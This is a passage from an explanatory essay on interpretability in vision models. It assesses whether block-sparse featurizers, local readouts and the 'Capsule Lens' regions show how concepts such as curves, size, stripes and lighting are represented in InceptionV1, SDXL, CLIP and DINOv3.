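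Even blocks of 16 directions used only two to four dimensions on average, as measured by stable rank. Stable rank divides a block's total variance by the variance along its strongest direction, so it can understate the number of dimensions a curve occupies. For the curve detectors in InceptionV1, for example, a single block covered all orientations of a curved edge, while individual neurons and autoencoder features each covered only some of them. As the edge rotated through 360°, 59% of the block's variance came from a pattern that completes one cycle, 18% from one that completes two and 12% from one that completes three. Each pattern needs two dimensions, so six dimensions account for 89% of the variance. If the 59% is split evenly between two directions, the stable rank is only 1/0.295, or about 3.4.

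A block can contain a curve, a flat patch or one of the convex regions proposed for DINOv2, but it doesn't show where the activations lie within it. If they form a circle, the block spans the whole plane, including the empty middle, so a straight edit within the block can still leave the manifold. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun took a "pretzel" block from the image generator SDXL and laid a grid over the region that activations occupy. Moving between grid points produced pretzels with different twists and knots. The pictures show that the block contains variation within one concept, but they don't show that any direction changes the same property throughout the block. The researchers also expect that other kinds of model will need other methods.

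### Do the pieces encode the same property?

If a researcher replaces a single size readout with a separate one for each region, the new set will always fit the training data at least as well, because every local readout could be the same as the original. A better fit is therefore evidence that the global direction was wrong only if it also holds on new photographs.

Each local readout also has less data. If 10,000 labelled photographs are split evenly among 100 regions, each readout has 100 photographs for 768 weights, so it can fit them perfectly without learning anything about size. Using only a region's ten coordinates solves this problem, but those coordinates describe the largest variations in the region and may leave out size if it causes only a small one.

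The boundaries between regions depend partly on the method. A different number of regions would move them, and two similar photographs on either side of a boundary could get different size readings. The directions within a region can also rotate together without changing the fit, so the first coordinate in one region has no particular relation to the first coordinate in the next. Where regions overlap, the researcher can check that neighbouring readouts agree on the same activations, but the dog and car regions may not overlap. Dog and car features may also exclude each other whatever property they represent, so a negative coupling between "small dog" and "large car" is no more informative than one between "small dog" and "red car". Only measured sizes can connect the two scales, much as the known means of the number lists connected the nine probes.

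One could instead try to enclose a whole concept in one simple region. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,000 visual concepts in *Capsule Lens*. For each concept, they averaged the activation directions of 50 images containing it, then recorded the largest angle from that average and the smallest and largest activation lengths. Across visual and text concepts, these regions contained 94.3% of new examples on average.

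That figure is little evidence about the shape of concepts. A new example has a 1 in 51 chance of exceeding the largest of 50 earlier values, whatever their distribution. With three such limits, about 3 in 51 new examples should fall outside, which gives 94.1% coverage. The regions also barely separated visual concepts from everything else, scoring 50 to 55% on a scale where 50% means no separation. At the lower end, more than nine in ten images without the concept also fell inside. A linear probe might still detect these concepts, because it can ignore the variation that makes the regions so wide.

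Tang and colleagues found a sign that the concept of stripes is fragmented in one of CLIP's image networks. Near the end of the network, images with stripes formed two groups at different angles from the average direction. The "stripes" direction could therefore be an average of two different directions, one for each group. But the groups may differ because they show different striped objects, and stripes may shift the activation the same way in both.

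Changing the property while keeping the object fixed can separate these explanations. Fel and colleagues tested lighting in DINOv3 this way, moving the sun around and above twelve computer-rendered objects. The strength of one block followed the measured brightness at each height of the sun, and they report that the pattern was consistent across objects. This is direct evidence that a block found without labels can track one property across different content. However, the evidence concerns the block's overall strength, and activations for two objects could become equally strong in that block while moving in different directions within it.
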